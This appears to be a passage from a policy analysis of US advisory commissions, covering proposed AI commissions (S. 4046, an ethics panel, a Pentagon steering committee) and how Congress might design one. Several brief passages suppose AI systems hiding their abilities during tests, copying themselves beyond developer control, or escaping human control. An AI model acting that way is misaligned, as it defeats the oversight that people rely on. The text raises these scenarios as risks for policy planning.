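| Enacted | A law or order in force accepts it | Yes, since December 2022 | Yes |
| Funded | The agency has money for it this year | Yes, with a dedicated fund for cyber aid | Reduced |
| Operating | A leader and staff are doing the work | Yes, under an ambassador | In part, with no ambassador |
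| Effective | Independent evidence shows that the problem has shrunk | Not established | Not established |

A count of laws would miss the change because the bureau would score the same on both dates. CSC 2.0 recorded the change, but its single category of partial implementation doesn't show that the law survived while the money and staff declined. A legislator could see from the separate entries that the bureau needed a nominee and an appropriation rather than another bill.

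The stages also don't always come in order. The bureau was operating eight months before Congress established it in law, because the secretary of state already had the authority to open it. The State Department had planned such a bureau before Solarium reported, so completing every stage would not prove that the commission was responsible.

Counting recommendations at each stage would take much more work than counting laws, and the last stage is the hardest to judge. Ma credits the bureau with helping other countries respond quickly to attacks and with combining American seed money with allied and private investment to crowd out Chinese technology firms. This is how the bureau's supporters describe its accomplishments. A fair test would check whether countries that received help recovered faster from later attacks than similar countries that didn't. The subpoena power that Congress gave CISA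 on Solarium's advice has a more concrete result. CISA used it to contact more than 3,000 organizations about vulnerable industrial equipment connected to the internet. The power is clearly operating, but judging whether it is effective would also require knowing how many of those organizations disconnected or repaired the equipment.

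## What the record suggests for bodies advising on AI risk

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal commission on the dangers of advanced AI. Legislators have proposed two commissions on related subjects, and Congress has ordered the Pentagon to form an internal committee on AI systems more capable than any in use today. None of the three has published any advice. The record of earlier panels gives some idea of how they would perform and how Congress might design a commission on AI risk itself.

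### Two bills and a Pentagon committee

| | Economy of the Future Commission | Ethics commission | AI Futures Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI's effects on jobs, education and taxes | Ethics of AI, biotechnology and other new technology | Military policy on advanced AI |
| Members | 10 voting members and 4 nonvoting officials | 17 experts | Senior Pentagon officials and officers |
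| Money | $5.25 million in total | $2 million a year for five years | None of its own |
| Ends | 120 days after its final report | 2032 | December 31, 2027 |
| Status | Bills in both chambers, not enacted | Senate bill, not enacted | Required by law, no public sign of it by June 30, 2026 |

In March 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who helped get the National Cyber Director into law, introduced S. 4046, a bill to create an Economy of the Future Commission. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* lists Google, IBM, Workday, several think tanks and several Virginia universities among the bill's backers. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced a House version, H.R. 8345, in April.

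PolicySoup's *S. 4046 (119th)* (2026) lists no activity on the Senate bill between its introduction and June, and there is no sign of any since. The House version went to five committees. Jim Langevin's separate bill for a National Cyber Director went to four and died. Unless Congress attaches the proposal to another bill this month, both versions will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

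In July, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed a commission on AI ethics. The president, congressional leaders and committees would choose its members from fields such as philosophy, religion, medicine and technology. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs until Democrats take over in January. States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) quotes two academics who liked the idea but had doubts about the details. Vardit Ravitsky, who leads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, wanted AI developers among the members. Julian Jonker of the University of Pennsylvania worried that the appointments could be partisan and that a focus on bioethics would leave out job losses and deepfakes.

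This commission would probably have little influence. Its subject is very broad, which Tama found to be a disadvantage, and its yearly budget would be less than half what the 2018 AI commission planned to spend. The bill only authorizes the money, so Congress would have to appropriate it separately.

Congress has already created the Pentagon's steering committee by law, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The committee is a version of a body Rounds proposed in July 2025 in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and second-ranking military officer lead it, and no private citizens serve on it, so it isn't a commission. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the members must write a policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at nearly any mental task). They must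 also forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries may do with it, and consider how commanders could override it. Their report is due on January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. The Pentagon had to set it up by April 1, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of June 30 that it had. The committee may exist anyway, since the Pentagon didn't have to announce it. Even if it does, the law requires a meeting only every three months, so the members might meet just three or four times before the report is due.

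The state of the Pentagon's other AI offices is not encouraging. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department's main AI office, whose head sits on the steering committee, was recently renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" under a presidential order. The office's website now names only two leaders, and spokespersons declined to identify others (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

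An internal committee has an advantage over a commission because its members can order their own staff to carry out what they recommend. But they work for the secretary whose policy they are reviewing. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend. A committee of his subordinates is unlikely to disagree with him in a published report.

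The committee will exist for 11 months after its report is due, with no further assignment from Congress. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had already asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee's plans. Legislators could use that time to find out which of the committee's proposals the Pentagon is carrying out and who is responsible for each.

### S. 4046 in detail

Rundle (2026) reports in *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* that Warner compared his proposed commission to Solarium. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), partly supports the comparison. Four of the ten voting members would be sitting legislators, who could introduce the commission's proposals themselves. The bill lists 12 committees from which leaders should choose these legislators, including those that write tax and spending bills.

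The method of appointment is a weakness. The Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would each name three voting members, and the two minority leaders would each name two. If different parties control the two chambers, each party would name five members. If one party controls both, as Republicans do now and Democrats will in January, it would name six of the ten. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which had the same six-to-four split, divided along party lines.

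The voting rule makes a party-line report easier. The bill's stated aim is "consensus" recommendations, but a simple majority of the members present and voting could adopt them. Seven members make a quorum, so four votes could be enough. The bill doesn't make clear whether the nonvoting officials count toward the quorum. If they do, six appointees of one party could meet with a single official and approve the report with no one from the other party present. Requiring eight votes out of ten would fix this, because the larger party would need votes from at least two of the other party's appointees.

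The co-chairs would come from different parties and chambers, which would encourage cooperation. Subpoenas would need their signatures, so either could probably block one. Even so, this would be one of the few commissions able to compel testimony, a useful power because much of the information it needs about AI belongs to private companies.

The nonvoting members would be the deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the treasury, so the administration could hear about proposals early and point out practical problems without being able to vote them down. Each department's secretary would have to send Congress an assessment within 60 days of the final report. That would be useful, but the secretaries wouldn't have to say what they will carry out, which Congress did require of the Pentagon after the 2018 AI commission.

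The bill bars congressional leaders from appointing anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. This rule addresses the main complaint about the 2018 commission, but it is hard to apply. The duties include tax policy, in which everyone has an interest, and many people who have recently worked on building AI own shares in AI companies. Leaders could read the rule strictly enough to exclude most of these people or loosely enough to exclude almost nobody. The bill does not require members to publish their holdings, and it exempts the commission from the open-meeting and open-records laws, so outsiders would struggle to find out how leaders applied the rule.

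The bill handles funding better. It appropriates the $5.25 million directly, so the commission would not have to wait for a spending bill. The Afghanistan War Commission's experience suggests that it otherwise might. The commission would last about 17 months, so it would have roughly $3.7 million a year. That should pay for a small professional staff, especially with detailees, whom agencies could lend for free.

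The schedule is the more serious problem. The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law, not from the first meeting. If it became law on March 1, 2027, leaders would have until mid-April to choose members, the interim report would be due on October 1, and the final report on April 1, 2028. The commission would have 13 months for everything, and Solarium's executive director thought that many commissions spend 12 to 18 months just getting organized.

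The interim report would also have to estimate how AI will change employment five and ten years later in each of about a thousand industries. The commission would have to state its confidence in the estimates, which would help, but it would have little basis for such detailed forecasts. Preparing them could use up the months when the staff should be finding out what Congress might pass.

On the same schedule, the commission would close around the end of July 2028. The armed services committees usually write their versions of the NDAA before then, but Congress finishes the bill in December, when no staff would remain to defend the commission's proposals. A six-month extension would keep staff in place through December at little cost.

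The commission's subjects don't include catastrophic risk. Its duties cover worker training, unemployment insurance, energy for data centers, self-driving vehicles and the use of AI in government, but not testing models for dangerous abilities or keeping AI under human control. At the launch, Warner called some questions about AI "almost existential," and Rounds spoke of weapons that can act on their own, but the bill's clause on robots excludes the Defense Department.

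The commission would also share its subject with at least two other groups. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former House Speaker Paul Ryan lead a private panel that is seeking money from companies as well as charities, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. On December 2, a task force run by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chip company NVIDIA published 19 recommendations on AI and work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). Congress might learn more from a commission on risks these groups are not studying.

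### Speed or depth

Zoë Baird, who advised Raimondo at the Commerce Department, proposes such a commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) and suggests a first report within six months. It would advise on what the government should do, what duties AI companies should have, how they should share information about dangers, and which agreements to seek with other countries, including China.

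Political interest in AI risk can disappear quickly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterward, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already working on a safety bill, and that OpenAI's chief lobbyist wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now." The negotiators considered requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block certain models, with a role for the courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled, before a commission appointed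 on the day Coxon resigned would have held its first meeting.

Baird's examples don't show that commissions can work this fast. She cites the Aspin-Brown and 9/11 commissions, but the first achieved little, and the second reported almost three years after the attacks. Her better example is a task force at the Markle Foundation, which she used to head. By her account, the task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence in six months in 2002, and agencies soon began to follow it. But in 2005 the former 9/11 commissioners still gave the government a D for information sharing.

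A slower commission can collect evidence that changes minds. The 9/11 Commission's authority came partly from a long investigation, which no panel could manage in six months. But developers release new frontier models many times a year, so a long technical study could be out of date by the time it is published. Congress's schedule for AI assessments at the Pentagon already has this problem. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the fiscal 2026 NDAA gave the department until June 2027 to write a method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major, although some of the most powerful ones may have very few users.

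Some questions about AI will matter whichever model is newest: who may inspect a model before release, who must be told about an accident, and who can order a company to stop. A commission could answer these in an early report and take longer over technical matters. It should leave numerical thresholds to an agency that can revise them. If it reports in stages, as the 2018 AI commission did, it should also open its meetings from the start.

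### Who gets a vote

Both Baird and Ravitsky want AI developers on the panels they discuss. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and a commission without that knowledge might propose tests that don't work. Members from industry may also help persuade legislators who fear that regulation will harm the economy.

But a commissioner from a large AI company could gain or lose a great deal from a single sentence in the report. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November elections, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Half the members of Europe's expert group came from industry, and its document lost its firmest language even though no company controlled the vote.

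A commission can draw on company employees' knowledge without making them voting members. It can question company engineers under oath, hire people who have recently left the laboratories, and give current employees an advisory role like the one S. 4046 would give deputy secretaries. Voting members could have industry experience if they sold their shares and published their remaining interests. These conditions would discourage some good candidates, but a risk commission with five company executives would probably lose more in public trust than it gained in expertise.

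Employees of safety organizations pose a similar but smaller problem. Some of these groups depend on donors who want strict regulation, so their staff should also disclose who pays them. The commission would need some members who have not taken a public side, such as former judges, accident investigators or people who have regulated aviation or nuclear power.

### One report or a standing body

A commission that closes after one report can't respond to a new AI model or notice when its advice no longer makes sense. The Cruz-Warnock commission would avoid this by operating until 2032. The Gilmore Commission reported every year, which kept it advising after the September 11 attacks changed the problem it was studying.

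Bodies that last longer face other risks. A new president can leave seats empty, as happened at the privacy board, or dismiss the members, as happened at the Cyber Safety Review Board. Annual reports also attract less attention than a single report, and a panel that needs money every year may avoid offending its funders.

Much of the work that continues after a commission ends belongs in an agency. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models, but it is part of an institute that writes voluntary standards and does not regulate. A commission lasting about two years could decide what powers and staff such a center needs, draft the legislation, and spend its last six months promoting it. Congress could assign the follow-up to the Government Accountability Office, which would have less reason to be lenient than a successor body grading its own recommendations.

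### Agreement about uncertain risks

Unanimous reports do better in Tama's figures, and politicians can easily dismiss a divided commission. But experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a commission that insisted on one answer might produce a meaningless one or drop the subject, as Europe's expert group largely did with long-term risks.

Commission members don't need the same estimate of a risk to support the same policy. Suppose a reporting system for dangerous AI incidents would cost $50 million a year and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. A commissioner who thinks that chance is 5% a year would expect the system to prevent $5 billion in damage a year, and one who thinks it is 0.1% would expect it to prevent $100 million, so both should support it. They would disagree about a licensing system that had the same effect but cost $1 billion a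 year.

A commission could seek unanimity on what to do now, while publishing the range of its members' estimates and the reasons for them. For expensive measures, it could say what evidence would change the skeptics' minds, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests. This would be more useful to Congress than a vague compromise, but it would also give opponents quotations to use against the report, and some members would probably refuse to give numerical estimates. Still, the Warnock Committee's limit on embryo research became law despite open dissent on the committee.

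### Preparing before an incident

A serious AI accident would probably do more to get legislation passed than any report. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. If a commission waited for that moment, legislators would be writing rules in a few weeks with whatever proposals were available.

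Solarium's practice of drafting bills to accompany its recommendations suits this situation. An AI commission could draft one law giving investigators access to a company's records after an incident, and another letting the government suspend a model for a limited time. It could then test the drafts against several imagined incidents, such as a stolen model, an AI-assisted biological attack, and an AI system that copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control. A draft that would be useful in all of them is worth keeping ready.

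A law drafted before an emergency may not fit the problem that occurs, just as the old plan for an intelligence director only partly fitted the failures before September 11. Supporters can also use an emergency to pass unrelated powers that Congress would otherwise reject. Expiry dates would help, because legislators would have to review the law once the investigation was complete.

Preparation also can't make up for bitter disagreement about the event, as the biodefense panel found after COVID-19. After an AI accident, some people will probably blame the AI company, others the user, and others the government. An AI commission's most useful contribution may be to decide in advance who will investigate, since an agreed account of the facts would give legislators a starting point.

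### Possible vehicles in the next Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. On the morning after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated that they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if everyone voted, 29 Republican representatives.

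| Vehicle | What it could carry | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal 2027, if still unfinished | Rules for the Pentagon's own AI, possibly a commission | Late for new proposals, and already contentious |
| NDAA for fiscal 2028 | A commission, with testing requirements for military AI | Might not pass until December 2027 |
| A bill on frontier AI | Duties for companies, with a commission to review them | Possible veto |
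| Annual spending bills | Money for a commission or for government testing | Better suited to funding than to detailed rules |
| A resolution of one chamber | A select committee with subpoena power | Private citizens could not be members |

The NDAA is still the most likely route for a commission. Members of both parties already use it for proposals on advanced AI. In the U.S. Senate's *SA 6561*, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed amending the fiscal 2027 bill to address cooperation against AI security risks. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon prepare for artificial general intelligence. But the bill could also carry a measure to override state AI laws, which supporters tried to add to the NDAA in 2025.

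Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models. She and Obernolte earlier introduced the FRONTIER Act. Hashim expects stronger legislation to pass early in 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it after such a heavy defeat. That seems optimistic, because Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and according to the Reuters report, any such legislation is unlikely to succeed while he is president.

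A commission would be easier for him to accept because it can't require anything of a company, but for the same reason it could become an excuse for delay. If a strong safety bill is close to passing, opponents may suggest a year of study instead, which is what critics of commissions have always complained about. Baird tries to avoid this by asking Congress to require government safety reviews and outside reviewers inside AI companies without waiting for the commission. Congress could go further by creating the commission in the same bill as the first requirements and leaving it only the questions that legislators couldn't settle.

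If Trump vetoed any bill to create a commission, either chamber could still create a select committee by its own vote. The House did this in 2021 after the bill for a January 6 commission failed in the Senate. Such a committee could summon company executives and publish its findings, although its report would have less credibility if the minority party did not take part.

### Where the comparison with terrorism and cybersecurity fails

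The parties had few fixed positions on the subject Solarium studied, which is no longer true of AI. In 2026, candidates campaigned on AI, the industry and its critics both bought political ads, and voters in many places passed limits on data centers. The administration prefers cooperation with AI companies to regulation (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), while many Democrats want independent testing and legal liability. Tama found that commissions rarely overcome this kind of division.

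The division isn't complete, though. Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored both commission bills and the FRONTIER Act, and some of the strongest warnings come from AI companies. Agreement is therefore more likely on a few narrow measures than on how fast AI should develop.

Far more money is also at stake with AI. The 9/11 Commission's opponents were mostly officials defending their budgets and authority. An AI commission would advise on products that account for much of the stock market's value, and a company that disliked its proposals could lobby, sue or threaten to move. The commission would need evidence from competing firms that have good commercial reasons for secrecy. The 9/11 Commission could appeal to a president who had to answer to voters for withholding documents, but a company's directors don't face that pressure.

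Terrorism and cyberattacks also gave the government repeated chances to learn. The country's institutions survived September 11, and Congress could spend three years deciding how to improve them. If an AI system escaped human control or helped someone start a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, there might be no comparable period for hearings and reform. People disagree about how likely this is, but if it is possible at all, a method that depends on a disaster to make politicians act is much less suitable for the worst AI risks than it was for terrorism.

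Smaller accidents may give enough warning. In October, House Democrats asked the largest AI companies to report cases where their systems took actions their designers did not intend. A commission could study these cases closely, as aviation investigators study near misses, and use them to argue for rules before anyone dies. Politicians might not respond, because incidents that kill no one rarely frighten the public as much as fatal ones.
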